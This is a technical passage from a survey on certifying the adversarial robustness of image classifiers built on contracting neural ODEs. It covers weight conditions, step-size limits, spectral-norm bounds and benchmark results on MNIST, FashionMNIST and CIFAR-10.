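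A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix has a row for every pixel of every channel. Fortunately the rows repeat. With 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and a border of zeros one pixel wide, the diagonal entry for channel k is the centre weight w_k of the filter from that channel to itself. The row and column sums are at most S_in and S_out, the total absolute weights of the filters leading into and out of the channel. One inequality per channel is therefore enough:

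$$-2m\,w_k>\rho+S_{\text{in}}+S_{\text{out}}-2|w_k|.$$

Zakwan and colleagues offer two ways to use the condition. The hard version replaces each diagonal entry with

$$-\frac{1}{2m}\Big(\rho+\tau+\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|a_{ij}|+|a_{ji}|\big)\Big)$$

for some τ > 0, so the matrix always satisfies the condition. The previous diagonal entry cancels out of this formula, which means training controls the diagonal only through the other weights. The soft version adds the amount by which each row or channel violates the inequality to the training loss. All the experiments in the paper use the soft version for convolutions.

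### Searching for the worst slopes

Guglielmi and colleagues avoid the slack in Gershgorin's theorem by looking for the slope matrix that gives the largest logarithmic norm. Because μ₂(DA) is a convex function of D, its maximum occurs where every slope is either m or 1. With 64 units this still leaves 2⁶⁴ combinations, so they follow the gradient instead. If x is the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, then

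$$\frac{\partial\mu_2(DA)}{\partial D_{ii}}=x_i\,(Ax)_i.$$

The algorithm raises a slope when this product is positive and lowers it when the product is negative, until the slopes reach limits where no small change helps. An outer loop then adjusts m with Newton's method to find the smallest slope for which the flow is non-expansive. This loop took about five iterations on average.

During training, they run this calculation after initialisation and after every gradient step. If the required minimum slope is above 0.1, they subtract a multiple of the identity from A, increasing the multiple in small steps until a minimum slope of 0.1 is enough. For the example matrix, the multiple is about 0.86.

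The shift acts inside the activation, so it contributes −0.86D to the Jacobian, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. This contribution is −0.86 for a unit with slope 1 and −0.086 for a unit with slope 0.1. Adding −cz to the field instead adds the same contraction in every direction and leaves the certified radius unchanged.

The search can stop at a local maximum, so its result alone does not prove a bound. Guglielmi and colleagues give a 3 × 3 matrix with three local maxima at m = 0.2, where the logarithmic norm is 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. A search that stopped at the lowest would understate the flow's Lipschitz bound by a factor of 1.38 over one unit of time, and a radius based on it would be too large by the same factor.

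A proof needs an upper bound on the maximum. Their paper contains one for matrices with μ₂(A) < 0, which shows that the flow is non-expansive if m is at least 1 − |μ₂(A)|/‖A‖. For the 2 × 2 example, this threshold on m is 0.778, far above the true limit of 0.202.

### The smallest change that reaches a chosen bound

Shifting the whole diagonal is one way to lower ν(A). In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) instead look for the matrix Δ with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) that brings ν(A + Δ) down to a chosen target.

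Their algorithm fixes the size of Δ and adjusts its direction to reduce all eigenvalues above the target. It then increases the size until no eigenvalue exceeds the target. After each adjustment, it updates the worst slopes by switching those of individual units between m and 1, using the gradient signs given above. The algorithm takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

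The nearest matrix is unique, although the paper describes the problem as non-convex with possibly several solutions. The problem is non-convex as written because the constraint requires ν to equal the target. But the solution stays the same if ν may also be below the target, and the problem is then convex because ν is a maximum of convex functions of the weights. The difficulty is the number of slope combinations that the constraint has to cover.

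For the 2 × 2 example with m = 0.1 and a target of zero, the corrections differ greatly in size:

| Correction | Corrected matrix, row by row | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gershgorin diagonal | (−15, 1), (2, −15) | 17.7 |
| Multiple of the identity | (−2.86, 1), (2, −3.86) | 1.21 |
| Smallest diagonal change | (−2.95, 1), (2, −3.74) | 1.20 |
| Smallest change to any entry | (−2.17, 0.96), (1.55, −3.12) | 0.50 |

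The Gershgorin matrix contracts at rate 1.35, although the condition guarantees only that it does not expand. The smallest change mostly reduces the entry 2, which causes the expansion.

De Marinis and colleagues do not insist on contraction. They argue that it can cost too much accuracy and that a moderate Lipschitz constant above 1 is a better compromise. Their networks have a linear head W_h of norm 1 and, for the two simpler datasets, a linear encoder W_e whose norm they hold at its value after ordinary training. The scores then have Lipschitz constant at most

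$$\|W_h\|\,e^{\nu T}\,\|W_e\|=e^{\nu}\,\|W_e\|\quad\text{for }T=1,$$

so the target for ν sets the bound for the whole classifier. Of the three methods, this is the only one that comes with a bound on all three parts.

*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) constrains the weights differently, by building the field from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve Euclidean length. With suitable activations, the field's ordinary Lipschitz constant K is at most 1, so by Grönwall's inequality distances grow by a factor of at most 2.72 over one unit of time. On MNIST under PGD attacks of size 0.2, the model scored 67.9%, against 64.9% for a plain neural ODE and 67.5% for Yan and colleagues' model, which has a penalty on late movement. At size 0.3 it scored 11.6%, the lowest of the three. Purohit finds no clear advantage over Yan and colleagues' model.

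### A penalty is not a proof

A penalty discourages violations of the contraction condition, but training may still leave some if they lower the classification loss. A penalised network has a guaranteed contraction rate only if its final weights satisfy the condition. Zakwan and colleagues do not report whether theirs did.

The check would have taken little computation, since their MNIST model has eight channels and so needs eight inequalities. It is also hard to pass. With their choice of ρ = 2 and activation slopes between 0.1 and 1, every centre weight must be below −10 even if all other weights are zero. Each unit of absolute weight elsewhere in S_in or S_out lowers this limit by 5. Because the condition is so conservative, a network that fails it might still contract, but proving that would take a sharper test.

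Meeting the conditions on the weight matrices would guarantee little contraction for this model. With ρ = 2 and T = 0.1, the guaranteed factor is only about 0.905, so the certified radius would be about 10% larger than with a non-expansive flow, given the same margin, encoder and head. Training does not limit the encoder or the head.

Their sensitivity test also suggests that the model's robustness does not come from the guaranteed rate. They trained MNIST models with ρ between 0.1 and 15. If all of them had met the condition, the guaranteed factor would have ranged from 0.995 to 0.47, but average accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked images hardly changed. Either the penalty did not produce the intended rates, or the additional contraction did not affect classification.

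The paper's more general penalty gives an even weaker guarantee. It computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at states along the training trajectories and penalises those that violate the contraction condition. Even a penalty of zero would not guarantee contraction at states off those trajectories.

The other two methods enforce their bound instead of encouraging it. Guglielmi and colleagues restore the bound after each gradient step. De Marinis and colleagues compute the corrected matrix once, freeze it and retrain the rest of the network, so later training cannot undo the correction. Both methods search for the worst slopes and may not find them, so one would have to confirm the final value with a rigorous upper bound before using it in a certificate.

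### Accuracy under noise and attacks

Zakwan and colleagues compared penalised and plain versions of the same network on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both versions had a convolutional encoder, a convolutional flow and a fully connected head. They trained each version with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation:

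| Perturbation | MNIST, plain | MNIST, penalised | FashionMNIST, plain | FashionMNIST, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 65 ± 23 | 94 ± 4 | 75 ± 4 | 85 ± 1 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.2 | 45 ± 21 | 79 ± 8 | 47 ± 4 | 72 ± 2 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 37 ± 16 | 62 ± 12 | 35 ± 4 | 55 ± 4 |
| Salt and pepper, 10% of pixels | 76 ± 9 | 88 ± 4 | 69 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
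| Salt and pepper, 20% | 54 ± 11 | 68 ± 8 | 51 ± 4 | 57 ± 5 |
| Salt and pepper, 30% | 42 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 38 ± 5 | 42 ± 5 |
| FGSM, size 0.01 | 92 ± 2 | 95 ± 0.4 | 63 ± 1 | 72 ± 1 |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 67 ± 8 | 86 ± 2 | 31 ± 1 | 49 ± 2 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 42 ± 9 | 68 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 28 ± 2 |
| PGD, size 0.01 | 91 ± 3 | 95 ± 0.4 | 62 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 63 ± 12 | 86 ± 2 | 29 ± 1 | 47 ± 3 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

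The penalty did not reduce clean accuracy, unlike the CH-NODE's damping. The gains under FGSM and PGD are large compared with the variation between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise is too small to be sure of. The attacks are mild for MNIST, where Yan and colleagues used FGSM of size 0.3, ten times the largest size here.

Zakwan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 filters in the flow. The penalised models again did well on MNIST, with 69% and 70% accuracy under FGSM of size 0.03. On FashionMNIST with the strongest Gaussian noise, their accuracy was 48% and 42%, compared with 55% for the smaller filters. The figures for the plain models are the same as in the table above, so they do not show how much larger filters alone would change the result.

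Guglielmi and colleagues tested their shift on MNIST with a linear encoder that reduces each image to 64 numbers, a flow over one unit of time and a linear head. They compared it with the stable neural ODE of Kang and colleagues and with the field −Aᵀσ(Az + b). The Jacobian of this field, −AᵀDA, has no positive eigenvalues when the slopes in D are non-negative, so its flow is non-expansive for any weights.

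| Model | Clean | FGSM 0.02 | FGSM 0.04 | FGSM 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 97.1% | 89.3% | 65.6% | 34.3% |
| Shifted weight matrix | 96.8% | 91.9% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | 97.1% | 89.3% | 67.2% | 38.9% |
| −Aᵀσ(Az + b) | 93.2% | 82.0% | 63.8% | 35.7% |

The shift raised accuracy by 23 points under the largest attack and lowered it by 0.2 points on clean images. But the field in the last row, which is also non-expansive, was hardly more robust than the plain network. Training did not limit how much the encoder and head could amplify perturbations.

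De Marinis and colleagues used the same kind of network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and an encoder with three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They compared their method with the shift, with −Aᵀσ(Az + b), and with a head taken from Kang and colleagues that separates the classes widely. In the table, each dataset has its clean accuracy followed by its accuracy under FGSM of the size given, all in per cent:

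| Model | MNIST, clean / 0.06 | FashionMNIST, clean / 0.06 | CIFAR-10, clean / 0.006 | SVHN, clean / 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 97.7 / 49.5 | 88.2 / 10.9 | 74.6 / 32.1 | 91.7 / 28.2 |
| Smallest change to any entry | 97.7 / 83.7 | 88.4 / 44.0 | 76.2 / 47.3 | 92.2 / 53.3 |
| Smallest diagonal change | 97.8 / 79.6 | 88.4 / 53.0 | 75.9 / 47.9 | 91.9 / 53.4 |
| Shift by a multiple of the identity | 91.0 / 75.3 | 84.0 / 46.0 | 75.1 / 43.3 | 91.6 / 48.2 |
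| −Aᵀσ(Az + b) | 90.2 / 74.5 | 83.3 / 41.4 | 75.2 / 41.0 | 90.7 / 47.9 |
| Separated head only | 97.9 / 52.3 | 88.5 / 14.0 | 74.1 / 30.4 | 91.7 / 26.3 |

The two figures for one of their models may come from different networks, because De Marinis and colleagues chose the target for ν separately for each attack size by testing several values on held-out training images. A defender would have to choose one network without knowing how large the attack will be. The plain network's MNIST figures match those of the classifier in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, whose largest logarithmic norm was about 4.65, so there was much room to reduce the bound.

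A larger change to A sometimes worked better. For a given target, a correction restricted to the diagonal is at least as large as an unrestricted one, yet on FashionMNIST the diagonal version kept nine points more accuracy under attack. The size of the change is at best a rough guide to lost accuracy, because the rest of the network is retrained with the new matrix.

The results give mixed support to the argument for a constant above 1. On MNIST, the shift and −Aᵀσ(Az + b) lost six to eight points of clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 they lost none. The rest of the set-up also matters a great deal, since Guglielmi and colleagues' own shifted network had higher accuracy than the shift here on clean MNIST images (96.8% against 91.0%) but lower accuracy under perturbations of size 0.06 (57.7% against 75.3%).

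The head may explain the lost accuracy. A free head can scale up scores that the flow has compressed, but De Marinis and colleagues fix its norm at 1 in their stabilised models. They do not say whether the baselines had the same limit. If the head is the cause, the loss in accuracy may come from training with cross-entropy on small scores, which favours a large average gap over correct predictions. A different loss function might recover part of the accuracy.

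Both papers rely on single-step attacks. De Marinis and colleagues also use an l2 version of FGSM, with similar results. On FashionMNIST, for example, a perturbation of length 1.2 left the plain network with 13.6% accuracy and the diagonal version with 51.5%. Multi-step attacks could lower all of these accuracies. The CIFAR-10 perturbations are also very small, since 0.006 is about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

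### Gradient masking and the transfer test

Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist, but the gradients that the attack follows do not lead to them, so the attack fails and the network looks robust. This explains why the adaptive-step network of Huang and colleagues looked robust under PGD.

Zakwan and colleagues respond with a transfer test. They made adversarial examples on the plain network and showed them to the penalised one, then compared the result with attacks on the penalised network itself. If its gradients were useless, the borrowed examples might work better than the direct attack. They worked much worse, as the penalised network's MNIST accuracy shows:

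| Attack size | FGSM, direct | FGSM, transferred | PGD, direct | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| 0.02 | 84.9% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 94.9% |
| 0.03 | 68.0% | 88.3% | 64.9% | 89.3% |

Two other facts support their conclusion. The network takes fixed steps of 0.01, so the mechanism that Huang and colleagues identified is absent. PGD also does slightly more damage than FGSM, as expected of an attack that takes several steps along informative gradients.

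The test only rules out gradients that are less useful to an attack than another network's. An attack using partly masked gradients could still succeed more often than examples transferred from another network, yet miss most of the adversarial examples that exist. The plain network is also a weak source of transferred examples, because training with the penalty may have moved the decision boundary, and that alone would make examples built for the old boundary fail. Zakwan and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps, so it is hard to judge how thorough the direct attack was.

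*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. It tests three neural ODEs stabilised with Lyapunov functions, which make trajectories converge to an equilibrium, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255. Their accuracy was 55% to 59% under 10-step PGD, 16% to 25% under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, and 3% to 7% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

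Masking by the solver could have caused that gap, but so could a weak PGD attack. An ordinary residual network in the same experiments, with no differential equation and no defence, kept 52% under PGD but only 31% under single-step FGSM. A ten-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one, so PGD was probably too weak in these experiments. The experiments show that a model can have a good PGD score and almost no robustness, but none of the three models uses a contraction condition, so the penalised networks may not collapse in the same way. None of the three papers on weight conditions tests its models with a gradient-free attack.

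## Whether the guarantee survives numerical integration and rounding

The contraction rates derived so far apply to the exact flow, but a certificate has to hold for the numerical computation that approximates it. If the integration steps are too long, the numerical map can expand distances even though the exact flow contracts them. Finite-precision arithmetic also adds rounding errors.

### When a forward Euler step contracts

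Suppose the vector field has contraction rate c and Lipschitz constant M. Write Δ for the difference between two states and Δf for the difference between their velocities. A forward Euler step of size h turns Δ into Δ + hΔf, and

$$\|\Delta+h\,\Delta f\|^2=\|\Delta\|^2+2h\langle\Delta f,\Delta\rangle+h^2\|\Delta f\|^2\le(1-2hc+h^2M^2)\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The step therefore contracts if

$$h<\frac{2c}{M^2}.$$

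Over T/h steps, the Lipschitz constant is at most exp(−(c − hM²/2)T), so discretisation lowers the guaranteed contraction rate by hM²/2. With c = 1 and M = 10, a step size of 0.01 halves the rate and a step size of 0.02 reduces it to zero.

The penalised convolutional network that Zakwan and colleagues built in 2025 would be close to this limit. It uses h = 0.01, and its target of ρ = 2 corresponds to c = 1, so M must be below 14.1 to pass the test. Their contraction condition requires every centre weight to be below −10, which makes M larger than 10. A network could therefore satisfy the condition on its weights and still fail the test for the step size.

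### Longer steps for gradient fields

The limit 2c/M² is of no use for a flow that is only non-expansive, because c is then zero. Some of these flows still allow long steps. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-W^{\top}\sigma(Wx+b),$$

with activation slopes between 0 and 1. For any two states, the outputs of unit i differ by d_i times the difference between its inputs, where d_i is also between 0 and 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, an Euler step multiplies Δ by I − hWᵀDW. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1. The step is therefore non-expansive whenever

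$$h\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate the step-size limit with dx/dt = −x, where each explicit Euler step of size h multiplies distances by |1 − h|. At h = 3, the state overshoots zero so far that distances double, although the exact flow shrinks them by a factor of about 20 over the same time. Convex potential layers, a type of discrete Lipschitz layer, take a gradient-flow step of the largest size the limit allows.

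A theorem from numerical analysis covers both step limits. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, apply it to fields that satisfy

$$\langle\Delta f,\Delta\rangle\le-\beta\,\|\Delta f\|^2$$

for some β > 0. Forward Euler is then non-expansive for h ≤ 2β. The gradient field has β = 1/‖W‖², and a field with rate c and Lipschitz constant M has β = c/M². For other Runge–Kutta methods (schemes that may evaluate the field several times per step), the limit is 2rβ, where r depends on the method's coefficients. Their formula gives r = 1 for forward Euler and also for the classical fourth-order method. The fourth-order method is much more accurate, but the theorem guarantees no longer a step for it, and each step needs four evaluations of the field.

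### Rotation and the CH-NODE

Forward Euler increases distances at every step size when the exact flow is a pure rotation, which has β = 0. For example, the exact flow of dz/dt = Jz, where J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), keeps all distances constant. An Euler step of size h moves each point along the tangent to its circle, which takes it outside the circle and multiplies distances by √(1 + h²). Twelve steps of size 0.1 increase distances by 6%.

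The CH-NODE combines such a rotation with damping, so its step limit is tighter than that of a gradient field. Recall that the eigenvalues of its Hessian lie between c₁ and c₂, with midpoint m and half-width d. Splitting the Hessian into mI and a remainder of norm at most d, as in the derivation of the damping threshold, bounds the Lipschitz constant of one Euler step by

$$\sqrt{(1-hm\gamma)^2+h^2m^2\|J\|^2}+h\,d\sqrt{\gamma^2+\|J\|^2}.$$

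This is at most 1 if

$$h\le\frac{2c}{c_1c_2(\gamma^2+\|J\|^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad h\le\frac{1}{d\sqrt{\gamma^2+\|J\|^2}},$$

where c is the directly derived contraction rate. At the damping threshold itself c is zero, so no positive step is safe.

With the MNIST settings ‖K‖ = 1 and γ = 50, the model without J is a gradient flow whose field has Lipschitz constant 50.02, so the step must not exceed 2/50.02, or about 0.04. With J, the limit falls to about 0.03. Zakwan and colleagues used a step of 0.1. At that step size, a small difference along an unsaturated direction is multiplied by about 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4 in one step, whereas the exact flow would shrink it to 0.7% of its size in the same time. The Lipschitz bound on one layer is 4.003, which compounds to about 17 million over 12 layers.

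This example is only an illustration, because the paper does not report the trained norms or γ. Adjusting γ would not help much, because too little damping leaves the rotation uncontrolled and too much makes the state overshoot. With κ = 0.0004, no γ makes a step longer than about 0.031/‖K‖³ safe, so a step of 0.1 is guaranteed safe only if ‖K‖ is below about 0.68.

Zakwan and colleagues measured robustness to noise on MNIST in the discrete network itself, so that result holds whether or not discretisation preserves contraction. Contraction may not explain the robustness, however, because the discretised layers may not contract. Zakwan and colleagues require only a "sufficiently small" step and leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work. They measured derivative norms in the concentric-circles experiment, but the step there was 160 times shorter than on MNIST, so those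 norms don't show whether the MNIST layers contract.

### Shorter steps, implicit steps and direct bounds

The obvious remedy is to take more steps. In the CH-NODE example, covering T = 1.2 would need 41 steps instead of 12. For gradient fields, Ehrhardt and colleagues automate the choice by estimating ‖W‖ after each training update and using the smallest number of equal steps that satisfies h ≤ 2/‖W‖². Training can then increase the weights, but the extra steps make the network slower.

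Implicit Euler avoids the step limit by evaluating the velocity at the end of the step:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k+h\,f(z_{k+1},t_{k+1}).$$

For two solutions, Δ_{k+1} − hΔf = Δ_k. Taking the inner product with Δ_{k+1} and using the contraction rate gives

$$\|\Delta_{k+1}\|\le\frac{1}{1+hc}\,\|\Delta_k\|$$

for every h > 0. In the CH-NODE example, 12 implicit steps of 0.1 guarantee a factor of 0.982, the same as the exact flow to three decimals. Sherry and colleagues note that no explicit Runge–Kutta method preserves non-expansiveness at every step size, whereas implicit methods that meet an algebraic condition on their coefficients do.

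The drawback is that each step requires solving a system of nonlinear equations, because z_{k+1} appears on both sides. An iterative solver stops before it reaches the exact solution. If it leaves a residual of length q, the computed state is within q/(1 + hc) of the exact implicit step, and the certificate has to allow for that error.

A structure-preserving integrator keeps a chosen property of the flow, which must be the one the guarantee relies on. Symplectic Euler updates the position first and then uses the new position to update the momentum. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that on the rotation above it keeps the energy close to its initial value for any step size h below 2, whereas forward Euler makes the energy grow exponentially. However, symplectic Euler does not preserve distances. On the rotation it conserves x² + p² + hxp, where x is the position and p the momentum, so Euclidean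 distances can grow by a factor of up to √((2 + h)/(2 − h)), or 5% at h = 0.1. A symplectic map cannot shrink every distance, so a contractive model needs a scheme designed for contraction.

One can also bound the discrete layers directly and use the differential equation only as a guide to their design. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, alternate contracting and expanding steps. With orthogonal weights and slopes between a and 1, they bound the two kinds of step by

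$$\sqrt{1-2h_1a+h_1^2}\quad\text{and}\quad1+h_2,$$

and keep the product at or below 1. For a = 0.5 and h₁ = 0.5, the contracting factor is 0.866, which allows an expanding step of up to 0.155. Splitting both steps into two halves doubles the permitted lengths.

This bound does not use the symmetry of the contracting step's Jacobian. Using it gives a factor of 0.75 at h₁ = 0.5, so h₂ could be as large as 0.33. The guarantee also depends on exact orthogonality, which is only encouraged with a penalty in the convolutional network.

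In a small test on points in the plane, networks that mixed the two kinds of step reached a median accuracy of 98% with a median total integration time of 1.84. Networks with only contracting steps reached 97.3% and needed a time of 19.82. Requiring every layer to contract may therefore make a network longer than necessary.

### Adaptive solvers

An adaptive solver estimates its error after each step and tries a shorter step if the estimate exceeds a tolerance. This undermines the Lipschitz argument because two nearly identical images can lead to different sequences of steps, so the computed final state can jump as the image changes. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, even if each sequence of steps would contract on its own.

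A certificate is still possible if one can prove that the computed final state lies within a distance η of the exact one for every input. The errors at the original and the perturbed image can both work against the prediction, so with a linear head the radius becomes

$$r(x)=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)-2\eta\,\|w_y-w_j\|}{\|w_y-w_j\|\;e^{-cT}\;\mathrm{Lip}(\text{encoder})},$$

where the scores are the computed ones. In the earlier example with a score gap of 1, a row difference of 3 and a radius of 0.45, η = 0.01 lowers the radius to 0.43. At η = 1/6 the radius is zero.

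The solver's tolerance limits an estimate of the error in a single step, so it cannot be used as η, which must bound the true error after all the steps. Because the flow is contracting, it never magnifies earlier errors, so if the true error in each step is at most τ, the error after N steps is at most Nτ. But the bound τ must itself be proved, which requires an integrator that encloses the exact solution, like those used in computer-assisted proofs. A fixed-step solver is simpler to certify because it makes the network a known sequence of layers.

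### What accuracy at different step sizes can show

Guglielmi and colleagues tested how the step size affects their stabilised MNIST classifier. Their results in the previous section used forward Euler with h = 0.05. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under FGSM:

| Step h | Clean | FGSM 0.02 | FGSM 0.04 | FGSM 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.0% | 92.6% | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.0125 | 97.0% | 92.4% | 81.5% | 60.1% |
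| 0.025 | 96.9% | 92.4% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| 0.05 | 96.8% | 91.9% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 92.6% | 82.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.2 | 96.6% | 91.9% | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.33 | 94.7% | 90.2% | 81.5% | 63.5% |

They conclude that contraction seems to weaken at about h = 0.33. Accuracy can't show whether it does, because accuracy also depends on the encoder, the head and the margins. At h = 0.33, the longest step, the network has the lowest accuracy on clean images but the highest under the strongest attack, so judging contraction by accuracy under attack would make this step appear to contract best.

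Guglielmi and colleagues also state that a sufficiently small step preserves the contractivity of the flow. This holds for a positive rate c, but their training only brings the worst-case logarithmic norm down to zero or below. Suppose it is exactly zero, attained at the slope matrix D with unit eigenvector x. Then

$$\|(I+hDA)x\|^2=1+h^2\|DAx\|^2,$$

which is greater than 1 for every h > 0 if A is invertible. For the shifted 2 × 2 matrix from the previous section, an Euler step stretches that direction by 0.1% at h = 0.05 and by 4.8% at h = 0.33.

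A certificate can still be useful despite such small expansions, but it has to account for them. If the worst-case logarithmic norm is zero, the Lipschitz constant of the discretised flow over one unit of time is at most exp(h‖A‖²/2). If ‖A‖ were 3, for example, the bound would be 1.25 at h = 0.05 and 4.4 at h = 0.33. Guglielmi and colleagues do not report ‖A‖, so their table is not enough to calculate a guarantee.

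### Estimating spectral norms from the safe side

All these conditions depend on spectral norms, which software usually estimates by power iteration. The algorithm starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW and rescales it, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. W can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the starting vector is orthogonal to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimate may never converge to the true value.

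Underestimating a norm can invalidate the certificate. If the estimate for the encoder is 5% too low, the certified radius is about 5% too large. For a CH-NODE with ‖K‖ = 1, an estimate of 0.95 gives a damping threshold of about 24 instead of 25. In the gradient-flow limit the norm is squared, so the same error makes the permitted step about 11% too long. Ehrhardt and colleagues run one power iteration per training update, starting from the previous vector. This is usually adequate for training, but a final certificate needs an upper bound on the norm.

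Gram iteration supplies one. It starts with W₀ = W and repeatedly forms W_{i+1} = W_iᵀW_i, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

$$\|W\|\le\|W_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the bound tightens quickly. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, and a power iteration that starts midway between the two directions, the estimates are:

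| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

Gram iteration is more expensive because it multiplies whole matrices, but a certifier needs to run it only once after training.

### A formally verified certifier

Errors in certification software can matter far more than an error of a few per cent in a computed norm. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the code that Leino and colleagues had released for their globally robust networks and found three ways to make it certify predictions that were not robust.

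One flaw was in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before rescaling, which made the estimated norm too low for a layer with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves a ReLU network's function essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at l2 radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

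Another flaw was that the code certified the prediction at any radius when all class scores were equal, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find these inputs by gradient descent. The last flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which rounded the Lipschitz constants of a network with extremely small weights to zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. It computes norms by Gram iteration with exact fractions. To keep intermediate results manageable, it truncates them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the truncation error. It rounds square roots upwards. The proof relies on a few standard facts about norms as axioms.

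They applied it to networks trained with the method of Leino and colleagues. The last column shows how far the certified accuracy falls below the figure from the unverified code, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | l2 radius | Time to compute the bounds | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | 0.01 |
| FashionMNIST | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | 0.03 |
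| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | 0.22 |

Soundness cost almost no certified accuracy here. Once the bounds are available, checking one prediction takes about 8 milliseconds.

The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, so it does not cover the residual layers of a discretised neural ODE. The proof also assumes that the network computes its scores in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every layer. η could include a proved bound on this rounding error, which grows as precision falls. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, a discrete Lipschitz network from 2026 that uses reduced precision to make training more efficient. The validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, so verifying only the certification step would not be enough.

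## Certified accuracy compared with discrete Lipschitz networks

Papers on contracting neural ODEs appear to report accuracy on images under noise and attacks, but not certified accuracy. A few other ODE-based classifiers have certificates, but at the same radius they certify far fewer test images than discrete networks whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Some of those discrete layers are single Euler steps of a non-expansive flow, so basing a classifier on a differential equation cannot alone explain the gap.

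### Certificates for ODE-based classifiers

The closest figures come from *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022). Its certificate uses forward invariance, meaning a trajectory never leaves a given set of states after entering it. For a classifier, the set contains the states in which the correct class has the highest score.

In this model the image is not the initial state. The state η has one entry for each of the n classes. The entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and they are all equal at the start. The image x is a parameter of the vector field:

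$$\frac{d\eta}{dt}=f(\eta,x),\qquad \eta(0)=\left(\tfrac1n,\dots,\tfrac1n\right).$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest entry in the final state. The lead is the correct class's entry minus the largest other entry. A certificate for l2 radius ε requires the lead to grow at a rate of at least √2Lε at every state where it is zero. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity f in x. A perturbation shorter than ε changes the velocity by less than Lε, so it changes the lead's growth rate by less than √2Lε, and the lead still grows wherever it is zero. All classes tie at the start, so the lead becomes positive immediately and stays positive.

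Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues build f from orthogonal layers, which gives L = 1. They check the condition at grid points on the decision boundary and use Lipschitz bounds to cover the space between them. The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of classes. The method does not require computing trajectories, but its guarantee applies only to the exact flow, so a numerical solver could still step across the boundary.

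They compare their model with monotone equilibrium networks, whose state solves z = σ(Wz + Ux + b). This state is where the differential equation dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b) comes to rest. Suppose the symmetric part of W has no eigenvalue above 1 − m for some m > 0, and the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1. Then two inputs that differ by Δx have states that differ by some Δz with

$$\|\Delta z\|^2\le\langle\Delta z,\,W\Delta z+U\Delta x\rangle\le(1-m)\|\Delta z\|^2+\|U\|\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta z\|,$$

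so the Lipschitz constant of the state is at most ‖U‖/m. This has the same form as the limit ℓ/c for a contracting flow that receives the image throughout, with m in place of the contraction rate. Of the certificates with published scores, it is the nearest to one based on contraction.

All radii in the table are l2, and all accuracies are in per cent:

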